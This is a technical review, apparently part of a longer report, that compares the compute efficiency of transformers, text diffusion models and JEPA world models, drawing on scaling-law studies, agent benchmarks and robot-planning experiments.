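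Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* that a design that beats the standard transformer at a small size can do worse at a large one. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49), although it used 12% more FLOPs per pass. The Performer, which approximates attention to reduce the computation needed for long texts, hardly improved between the two largest sizes tested. Its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

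Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer improved fastest with scale, though it was not the best at every size. They gave all the models the same number of training steps and the same type of learning-rate schedule, following a recipe developed for a standard transformer, so some of the other designs might have scaled better with settings chosen for them.

*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compared four designs, including looped networks and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. They improved at roughly the same rate from different starting points. If the rates are the same, a multiple measured at one budget would hold at others. However, the largest budget was only 20 times the smallest, and over that range the difference between exponents of −0.06 and −0.05 would change the relative losses by only 3%.

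All these budgets are tiny by industry standards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues and Wang, He and colleagues both fitted their laws to budgets of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, while the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 380,000 times as much. In the *ArchSpace* tests, the fitted laws predicted losses to within 0.5% at up to ten times the largest fitted budget. That is encouraging, but a tenfold extrapolation covers only a small part of the 380,000-fold gap.

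### How much past progress depended on scale

The transformer may be the best example of an advantage that grows with compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years, and that the transformer accounted for a factor of only 7.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the compute that small transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, needed to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. By contrast, removing four later improvements from a modern transformer hardly changed how fast it improved with scale.

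Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, all the changes together might improve efficiency only 20-fold. If this is right, a promising rival to today's models could look unremarkable at the small scale of an academic laboratory. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Ever-larger transformers with sparse layers appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

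The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study draws conclusions about compute budgets 100,000 times larger than any it tested. Epoch AI was discussing an earlier version of the study, which estimated a total saving of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOPs. The estimate is now 3,360-fold, partly because it refers to a smaller budget. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that more thorough tuning might have helped the LSTMs. Their evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

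*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains depended on scale, but suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked harder for methods that work well in small runs. If this explanation is right, the history of transformers would be weak evidence of how much a cheaper approach could save at a small scale.

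Data may also have contributed more to progress than model design. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. Even so, a new network trained on recent data will look far better than it should when compared with an older model trained on older data.

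### Errors that make an approach look cheaper

A method can seem to save compute only because the baseline was poorly tuned. Developers of new optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's weights, often claimed to train models twice as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. But in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made AdamW itself up to twice as fast by adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

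Each method may need different settings, so using the same ones for all of them doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Stopping training early can also make the worse method look better, since the loss curves of two optimizers may cross as the learning rate falls near the end. Wang, He and colleagues used a single learning rate and one random seed for their diffusion comparison, so tuning might change the multiples they reported.

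The reductions in compute from separate improvements may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the reductions from individual changes since the LSTM and got a factor of 21.7, but combining all the changes in a small model reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

The models also have to be evaluated in the same way. Earlier studies scored diffusion models by an upper bound on their loss and autoregressive models by their exact loss. Wang, He and colleagues reduced the multiple for one diffusion design by 28% by calculating its exact loss, without any retraining. Losses per token are also misleading when models divide text differently. A loss of 1.0 nat per token with four characters per token is 0.25 nats per character. A loss of 0.9 nats per token with three characters per token looks lower but is 0.30 nats per character.

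Scaling estimates can change with how parameters are counted. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) estimated how fast the best model size grows with compute. On the same data, the exponent ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 depending on which parameters were counted. A looped network uses some of its parameters several times per token, so its size isn't directly comparable to that of an ordinary network. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) therefore compares the best loss at each compute budget, which doesn't depend on how parameters are counted.

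A system that uses fewer FLOPs isn't necessarily faster or more energy-efficient. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, the large Universal Transformer, a looped network, used 20% fewer FLOPs per pass than the large standard transformer. But it completed 1.6 training steps a second, compared with the standard transformer's 3.6. Some of this gap may reflect the hardware lottery, in which a design benefits from suiting existing hardware. A method can also save time and energy without reducing FLOPs, as Gundlach and colleagues note of FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention.

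Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input as it passes through the network, matched the large standard transformer's pretraining loss of 1.61. After fine-tuning, it scored 68.0 on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE, while the standard transformer scored 78.3. Loss may be more reliable for comparing closely related designs. Wang, He and colleagues compared five such designs on tasks, and the designs ranked the same by accuracy as by loss at the three largest budgets.

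### Approaches without a common loss

Unlike a language model's loss, a JEPA's loss measures the distance between a predicted representation and the real one, and the network itself determines what these representations look like. If training halved the length of every representation, the squared distance would fall by three quarters even if the model had learned nothing. This distance cannot be converted into nats of text, so an IsoFLOP comparison of a video JEPA and a language model has no common scale for their losses.

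Researchers can instead compare how much compute each approach needs to reach the same ability. They would choose tasks that both systems can attempt with the same information and tools, such as moving an object with a robot arm, and train each approach at several compute budgets. The compute multiple would be the ratio of the budgets at which they reach the same success rate. Patel and Han did something similar with ten text benchmarks, because the losses of models trained on different datasets weren't comparable.

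To include the cost of use, one can calculate

cost per success = (training + adaptation) ÷ number of successes + cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An approach's training cost has to include the cost of training any pretrained components it uses. If a video model relies on a pretrained language model to understand instructions, leaving out the language model's training would make the video approach look cheaper than it is.

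Comparing approaches by task scores takes larger experiments than comparing them by loss, because small models often do no better than chance. Wang, He and colleagues had to discard three of their eleven benchmarks because the results were too close to chance or too noisy. The choice of tasks also affects which approach scores higher. In Patel and Han's tests, models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. They suspect that their benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, tested little of what models learn from the Pile. Similarly, a comparison based only on robot control could favour a video model, and one based only on written exams could favour a language model.

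## Is generating text by diffusion cheaper?

Text diffusion is the easiest alternative to compare with next-token prediction, because both kinds of model assign probabilities to text and so can be measured by the same loss. Diffusion models cost more to train but can generate text faster, so which kind is cheaper depends on how much text the model will generate, how many people will use it at once, and how much training text is available.

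### Filling in masked text

The idea comes from image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Most text versions use masks as the noise. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, describe a training step as follows:

1. Draw a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token of a training text with a mask symbol with probability r.
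3. Train the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

The loss is

(1/r) × (sum of −ln p(true token) over the hidden positions)

Suppose r is one third and the step hides "capital" and "Paris" in the six-token text "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their negative logs sum to 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916 nats. Dividing this loss on a third of the text by r gives an estimate of 2.75 nats for the whole text.

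Unlike BERT, a diffusion model is trained at every masking rate, so it can also generate text from a fully masked sequence. In each pass, it predicts every masked position at once. A program keeps the most confident predictions, for example those above 90%, and leaves the rest masked for the next pass. If this reveals four tokens per pass on average, generating 100 tokens takes 25 passes, compared with 100 passes for an autoregressive model.

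Revealing several tokens in the same pass risks mismatches because the program draws each token independently. Suppose two masked positions could hold "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. If the program draws both tokens in one pass, it produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half of the time. If it reveals "New" first, the next pass will give "York" a high probability. The basic method also can't change a token after revealing it, so mistakes are as permanent as in autoregressive text. Some newer versions can mask a revealed token again or edit it.

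### Writing in blocks

A model that fills in a whole text at once needs to know the length in advance. It also can't simply reuse a KV cache, because each newly revealed token changes the vectors at the other positions. Block diffusion solves both problems by writing blocks in order:

p(text) = p(block 1) × p(block 2 | block 1) × p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) × …

Within a block, the model fills in the masked tokens over several passes, then stores the finished block in the cache and starts the next one. With a block size of one, the model predicts a single masked token from the text before it, which is next-token prediction. The block size therefore sets how close a model is to an autoregressive one. Nearly all large diffusion language models now work in blocks, usually of 4 to 32 tokens.

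### The cost of training

The best-known estimate, from Nie and colleagues in 2025, is that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 1,700 models, changing one part of the method at a time and fitting loss curves to the results. The table gives their compute multiples for diffusion models trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs.

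| Diffusion model | How they scored it | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | Upper bound on the loss | 17.8 |
| Whole text at once | Exact likelihood | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32, one network | Exact likelihood | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder-decoder | Exact likelihood | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16, encoder-decoder | Exact likelihood | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8, encoder-decoder | Exact likelihood | 4.6 |
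| Blocks of 4, encoder-decoder | Exact likelihood | 3.0 |

The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 is the 28% reduction from exact scoring mentioned earlier. The old score averages over random orders of revealing the tokens, while the exact score uses the order a program follows when it generates text, revealing the most confident predictions first.

Switching to blocks of 32 reduced the multiple to 9.6, even though each training step then takes about twice as much compute because the network processes both a clean and a masked copy of the text. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language. The encoder-decoder saves compute because its encoder reads the finished text and its decoder fills in the current block, so neither copy passes through every layer.

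The remaining reductions come from smaller blocks, which make the model closer to autoregressive and limit the benefit, because a model with blocks of four can write at most four tokens per pass. The exact score is also for a model that reveals only one token per pass. Revealing several at once can lower quality, and the multiples don't include that loss.

Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest two reasons why diffusion needs more compute. An autoregressive model is always trained on the same task, while a diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens from any selection of the others. The diffusion model's loss also covers only the hidden tokens, which are half of the text on average.

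The multiple might shrink as models grow. In Wang and colleagues' fitted curves, it falls by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute for the whole-text model, but by only 2–6% for the encoder-decoders. These rates are uncertain because the experiments covered less than a twentyfold range of compute. Other forms of diffusion seem to need more compute. Wang and colleagues cite multiples of 23 for a version that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, and 20 for one that works with continuous vectors.

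A developer can avoid most of this expense by converting an existing autoregressive model. Two of the diffusion models that Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* began this way. Dream 7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, and Fast-dLLM v2 needed only light fine-tuning of a similar model. Conversion gives the model a new way of generating text, but the model still depends on next-token pretraining.

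### When training text is scarce

The compute multiples are for models that see each training text about once. To test what happens when models reuse a small collection many times, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes through the data (epochs).

After one epoch on 100 million tokens, the autoregressive model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 against 10.65. Autoregressive models trained for longer reached their best loss, 3.71, after 50 epochs. With more repetition they began to overfit, fitting the training text more closely but predicting new text less well. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting.

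To measure how quickly repeated text loses its value, Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

U is the number of unique tokens and E is the number of epochs. A larger R means repetition stays useful for longer. They estimated R at about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. After 100 epochs on 100 million tokens, each model has trained on 10 billion tokens. By the formula, this is equivalent to training the autoregressive model on about 3.1 billion fresh tokens and the diffusion model on about 9.1 billion.

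Diffusion overtakes only if the developer has enough compute for all these repetitions. The fitted crossover is at about

C = 192 × U^2.174 FLOPs

For 100 million tokens, this is 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and doubling the amount of text multiplies it by 4.5. For 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 90,000 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. That figure means little, because it is extrapolated so far from data on at most 100 million tokens. But the result seems much more relevant to fields with little data, such as robotics or medicine, than to a company that can train on most of the web.

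The advantage carried over to most benchmarks. When both were trained on 500 million unique tokens, the best diffusion model beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine. It scored 79.1% on science questions, compared with 67.8% for the autoregressive model, but did slightly worse on two tests of everyday reasoning.

One of Prabhudesai and colleagues' own experiments weakens the case for diffusion itself. They trained autoregressive models on the same texts with the tokens in several different orders. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 epochs came close to that of diffusion. Much of diffusion's benefit therefore seems to come from practice at predicting tokens in many orders, which an autoregressive network can also get. Randomly dropping attention connections or hiding input tokens didn't help the autoregressive models. However, all the models used the same weight decay, a standard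 defence against overfitting, and stronger decay might have narrowed the gap with diffusion.

### Where the speed comes from

The developers of open diffusion models themselves measured the 2.5-fold speed advantage mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues also cite commercial developers who claim their models are up to ten times as fast as autoregressive models.

The speed comes from using computing capacity that autoregressive generation leaves idle. In every pass, a GPU fetches the model's weights from memory. With only a few users, it spends most of its time waiting for the weights, so computing 32 positions takes hardly longer than computing one. Wang and colleagues estimate that memory stops limiting NVIDIA's H100 at about 300 FLOPs per byte fetched, or roughly 300 token positions per pass. Eight users with blocks of 32 tokens give 256 positions, close to that threshold, as do 32 users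 with blocks of eight.

Suppose a diffusion model completes a block of 32 tokens in eight passes. If the chip would otherwise be idle, this is about four times as fast as 32 autoregressive passes. But the model computes 8 × 32 = 256 positions to write those 32 tokens, which is eight times the arithmetic an autoregressive model needs. An autoregressive model with 300 simultaneous users already keeps the chip busy, so the extra arithmetic would slow the whole service. Diffusion could therefore cost a large provider more per token, but it would benefit a small provider or a customer who needs a fast answer. Long contexts may shift the balance towards diffusion, because each pass also has to fetch every user's KV cache and diffusion needs fewer passes.

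Speed also depends on the software. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA were slower than the autoregressive models even with software meant to speed them up. Two models that write in blocks exceeded 150 tokens per second.

Inception, a startup that specialises in text diffusion, makes the largest commercial claims. Its *Diffusion at Scale* reports that its Mercury 3 model, released in October 2026, generates 1,068 tokens per second. That would make it four to eight times as fast as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at similar or better quality. But Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3* that Inception reported the benchmark results itself.

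Mercury 3 normally costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with both prices halved at launch. Hiner (2026) found in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that the launch price for input matched that of Haiku 5.5 and Luna, so the normal price would be twice theirs. The input price matters most for long-running agents. In the earlier example of a 200-turn agent with caching, output made up only about 3% of the bill, so cheaper output would have saved almost nothing, although faster output could still have saved time.

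### What lower latency is worth

Tokens per second are only part of what a user experiences. IlSoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* distinguishes this rate from the wait before the first token, which can matter as much in a spoken conversation. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that Inception measured total answer times of 1.7 seconds for Mercury 2, 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning. These times also depend on how many tokens each model writes and on the hardware.

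An agent has to wait for the model at every step, so faster generation saves time at each one. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls that each produce 300 tokens. Writing them takes 100 seconds at 150 tokens per second and 15 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. If the agent also waits three seconds per step for a tool, the whole task drops from 250 seconds to 165, so a model that is 6.7 times as fast makes the agent only 1.5 times as fast.

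The gain is larger when the model's own work takes most of the time. Augment Code, which makes programming tools, uses Mercury to shorten the context and select tools. According to Inception, as reported by IlSoftware.it, this cut processing time in one setup from about 150 seconds to 27. Low latency matters most when a caller is waiting for a reply or a robot has to react to something moving. For a coding agent that works overnight, a better success rate would usually matter more than speed.

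### Early tests of diffusion agents

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues found that diffusion models did very badly as agents. They compared four diffusion models with two autoregressive models of similar size on 336 tasks, allowing up to 30 steps for each. The tasks took place in three simulated environments, which involved household chores, science experiments, and moving objects around a grid. A separate test of 758 examples measured whether the models could call software tools correctly. The table shows average success rates. The single-turn tool-call results come from the test's "live" categories.

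| Model | Generation | Simulated environments | Single-turn tool calls | Multi-turn tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Autoregressive | 45.0% | 78.0% | 12.5% |
| Ministral 8B | Autoregressive | 31.8% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 7.5% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | Diffusion | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| dLLM-Var 8B | Diffusion | 2.0% | 34.1% | 0.0% |

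In the simulated environments, the diffusion agents often repeated an action that had just failed. One agent looking for a pan went to the same cabinet three times, although it had already seen that the cabinet held only a bowl and a plate. In tool calling, the models often produced malformed commands. When a user asked for a song, one model chose the right function and title but put stray quotation marks and colons around them.

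Lu and colleagues attribute the malformed commands partly to refining continuous representations before turning them into tokens. That explanation doesn't fit models such as LLaDA, which replace masks with ordinary tokens. A more likely cause is revealing tokens that depend on each other in the same pass, such as a pair of quotation marks that have to match. Changing the decoding method raised Fast-dLLM v2's single-turn score from 0% to 30.7%, so the original method caused part of the problem.

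The tests don't isolate the effect of diffusion, because the models had different training data and none received further training as an agent for the study. The diffusion models also did better in a supporting role. When LLaDA summarised a Qwen agent's history, the agent succeeded in 40.5% of the simulated tasks, compared with 34.9% when Qwen wrote the summaries. Both results were below the 45.0% Qwen reached in the main test without summaries.

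### Why diffusion agents repeat themselves

Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, attribute the repeated actions to revealing confident tokens first. The failed action is already in the context, so the model can easily fill in the masks by repeating it. In 208 situations where an action had just failed, they replaced the agent's goal with other goals. LLaDA still favored the failed action over a useful alternative, almost regardless of the goal.

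They therefore score each possible action by how well the model can restore the task description from it. Suppose the model gives the failed action a probability of 0.6 under both the real goal and one other, equally likely goal. The action then provides no evidence about which goal the agent has, so the real one gets a probability of 0.5. If a useful action has a probability of only 0.2 under the real goal and 0.05 under the other, the real goal gets a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, and the useful action scores higher.

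This raised LLaDA's success on household tasks from 8.7% to 16.2% in the best case. That is still low, and the agent must generate and score 20 candidate actions at each step, which uses up much of the time that diffusion saves.

### Later models and matched training

Additional training has helped more. In *Metacognitive Decoding*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same LLaDA model on examples of tool use, and it got 66.5% of live single-turn calls right. LLaDA2.0-mini, a newer and larger diffusion model, reached 69.7% without that fine-tuning. These results aren't directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' because the test samples differ and the fine-tuned model was trained on the kinds of tasks in the test. But they are close enough to Qwen's 78.0% to show that diffusion models can learn to write correct tool calls.

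Zhao and colleagues also found a source of wasted compute specific to agents. An agent has to stop after a tool call and wait for the result, but a model with fixed blocks keeps computing positions to the end of the block. If the call takes 20 tokens and the block has 32, every pass wastes compute on the last 12 positions. They trained a small controller to shorten the block and decide when to accept tokens. For live tool calls, it reduced the fine-tuned model's arithmetic by 43% and raised accuracy to 71.0%.

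The fairest comparison of complete agents is *DLLM Agent*, in which Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Huawei fine-tuned an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same examples and gave them the same harness. On 110 questions that required searching the Chinese web, both agents got 15.5% right. The diffusion agent finished over 30% sooner, partly because it averaged 13.0 turns instead of 14.8. However, it produced an invalid action in 6.4% of episodes, compared with 1.9% for the autoregressive agent, and its confidence was a less reliable sign that it was right.

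Each agent gave about 17 correct answers, so their scores could easily differ by several percentage points on a larger test. Still, the result shows that a diffusion agent can match an autoregressive one in less time under equal conditions, at least when neither is very good. The autoregressive agent did better when each search depended on the previous answer, while the diffusion agent did better when it had to satisfy several conditions at once.

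Tests on longer and more varied work are still scarce. *DiffuPlan* (2026) lets a diffusion agent edit its plan, but tests this only on questions that need short plans and searches of Wikipedia. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a diffusion agent with 8 billion parameters beat autoregressive agents at computational chemistry using a fixed set of tools. It also says that diffusion models become much harder to train as they grow and as tasks get longer, which may make autoregressive models more practical for current products.

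## Is predicting representations cheaper than predicting tokens?

A text diffusion model can produce tokens in a different order, but it still has to predict every one. A JEPA instead predicts an abstract representation of the missing data, without filling in the details. Yann LeCun expects this to make AI need less compute and plan better, and he left Meta to build a company, AMI Labs, on the idea. The evidence so far suggests that it saves compute when a robot plans from video. For text, the best-known versions keep next-token prediction and add representation prediction to it.

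### LeCun's design for an agent

LeCun first set out his design in a 2022 position paper. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, gives its current form. Apart from a memory, an agent has four main parts:

- Perception turns sensor data into a representation of the current state of the world.
- A world model predicts the next state from the current one and an action that the agent might take.
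- Cost functions measure how far a predicted state is from the goal and whether it breaks a safety rule.
- A search tries out imagined sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

The design changes the objective and the output, but most of the JEPAs that LeCun has worked on are still transformers.

Searching gets harder as plans get longer. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a trillion sequences of twelve steps. LeCun proposes a hierarchy of world models, in which each level sets subgoals for the one below. To get from his office in New York to Paris, the top level would choose an airline and a way to reach the airport, and lower levels would work out how to get down to the street and hail a taxi. If good subgoals divided the twelve steps into four stretches of three, the search would cover only 4 × 1,000 sequences, plus the choice of subgoals.

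The slides contrast this with agents built on language models, which LeCun says have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". That is too strong for agents that write out and compare plans before they act. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) makes the narrower claim that a pure language model does no search, though some systems add it by generating many candidates and scoring them.

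### How a JEPA learns

In a video JEPA, one training step works like this:

1. A program hides parts of a clip.
2. The context encoder, a neural network, turns the visible parts into vectors.
3. A second network, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and produces a vector for each hidden part.
4. The predictor receives the context vectors and the position of a hidden part, and outputs a guess at that part's vector.
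5. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss:

loss = average distance between the predicted and target vectors

No step reconstructs the pixels. However, the loss can reach zero if both encoders output the same vector for every clip and the predictor simply repeats it. The vectors then carry no information about the video, a failure researchers call collapse. This can't happen in next-token prediction, because the targets are tokens from real text, which training can't change.

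One defence is to move the target encoder's weights slowly towards the context encoder's. After each training step, they become, for example, 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the context encoder's. The loss never adjusts the target encoder directly, so training can't simply push both networks to output the same constant. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has little theoretical support, since the procedure doesn't generally minimise any well-defined quantity.

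Contrastive methods instead push the vectors of different examples apart. LeCun now prefers a third method, which adds a penalty to the loss. SIGReg, the version in LeWorldModel, projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder for any direction in which the projected values don't form a bell curve. If the encoder gave every clip the same vector, the values in each direction would form a single spike, so the penalty would be large.

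### Where the savings should come from

LeCun mainly argues that most detail in sensor data is impossible to predict and useless for planning. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, a robot about to pick up a cup needs to predict where the cup will be, but not how the light will flicker on the table, which a model that generates video has to produce anyway.

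He also argues that expert-written training answers for language models become "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows. He says a planner with a good world model could attempt a new task once it had the goal, without demonstrations of that task.

LeCun concedes that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" in language, because a model can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for all possible video frames. By his reasoning, predicting representations should save a lot of computation for video and much less for text.

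He also estimates that a four-year-old has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves in 16,000 waking hours, slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text in a typical language model's training data. But successive moments of vision are highly repetitive, so similar byte counts don't imply similar amounts of information. Video alone also doesn't produce a toddler's abilities. The largest JEPA described here lacks them even though it learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times what the child has seen.

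### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

That model comes from *V-JEPA 2*, a 2025 paper in which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained encoders with up to 1 billion parameters on internet video and a million images. They estimated that training the largest encoder on long, high-resolution clips throughout would take about 60 GPU-years. Using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about 7 GPU-years. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $125,000, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier language model.

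This first stage used no data about actions. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The data contained no rewards or task labels. The predictor learned to output the representation of the next frame, given the representation of the current frame and the arm's movement.

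To act, the system receives a picture of the goal and encodes it. It samples 800 random movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each result is from the goal's representation. It then samples 800 more movements close to the best ones, repeats this for ten rounds, and carries out the resulting movement. Then it takes a new picture and plans again.

The main comparison was with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Assran and colleagues trained it further on the robot data and gave it the same kind of search. They also tested Octo, which imitates demonstrations and does no planning. The table shows success rates over ten attempts at each task, in a laboratory that didn't appear in the training data.

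| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

On one gaming GPU, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes. Picking up and placing an object required 18 movements, so planning took about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2 also evaluated ten times as many candidate movements in each round, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate.

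This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting representations. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as V-JEPA 2's predictor, and it builds each prediction over several passes. It was trained on far more video (20 million hours), but it could evaluate only a tenth as many possible movements. Assran and colleagues also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. LeCun could reply that a small predictor is enough because it can ignore detail. To test that, researchers would need to train a generative model of the same size on the same video.

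V-JEPA 2 represents each frame with 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers, while a colour frame at the resolution it used has 196,608 pixel values. So the saving doesn't come from a shorter description of the scene, either. The representation is abstract in the sense that it can leave out what is hard to predict.

The experiment gives some support to LeCun's argument about adaptation, because the robot handled new objects without demonstrations of the tasks. But people did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, and the system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of movements. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues add that prediction errors accumulate over longer plans, so LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ argument against language models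 also applies to his own planner. Replanning after every movement limits how much the errors accumulate.

### A much smaller world model

LeWorldModel shows how little compute and tuning a JEPA can need on simple tasks. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours, using recordings of actions and the resulting images. Each frame becomes a single vector of 192 numbers. The loss has two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg, so developers have one important setting to tune, compared with six for PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learned directly from pixels.

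Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM and with DINO-WM, which uses a frozen image encoder trained on about 124 million pictures. LeWorldModel beat both at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube in 3D, but better when both had the same compute for planning. In the simplest task, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both, possibly because SIGReg forces data with little variety to spread out in too many directions.

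It planned in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. DINO-WM also predicts representations, and it is slower mainly because it uses about 200 times as many vectors for each frame. The result therefore shows the value of a compact representation rather than an advantage over generative models.

Maes and colleagues also altered some of the recordings. The prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. Colour doesn't matter for pushing a block, so this is the kind of detail LeCun wants a model to drop. It would matter for sorting red blocks from blue ones, but the encoder learns what to keep before anyone has chosen the task.

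Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LeCun's reasoning more directly in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. They found that predicting representations worked better than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable and when planning was difficult. In their theory, representations with more dimensions can capture more of how the world changes, but the model needs more data to learn them.

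### Why text is harder for a JEPA

In text, the unpredictable part is often the part that matters. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to complete "She poured herself a cup of ___", and the target encoder represents tea as (1, 0) and coffee as (0, 1). A predictor that minimises squared distance has to output one point, and the best choice is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which represents neither drink. The loss is then 0.5 whichever word is right.

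The encoder can remove this loss by giving tea and coffee the same vector, but then the representation no longer distinguishes them. A language model avoids this problem because it gives each word its own probability, here 0.5.

Dinh and Vo (2026) argue in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that this is why JEPAs have spread through image and video research but not text. A JEPA works well if the possible targets lie close to a single point. The surroundings of a hidden image patch usually narrow the targets that much, but a gap in a sentence can have several good completions with different meanings.

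To test this, they trained an image JEPA on 100,000 pictures and a text JEPA on 100,000 sentences, with similar settings. The image model stayed stable. The text model's vectors for different inputs became more and more alike and were of little use for other tasks. The same thing happened with five different samples of sentences.

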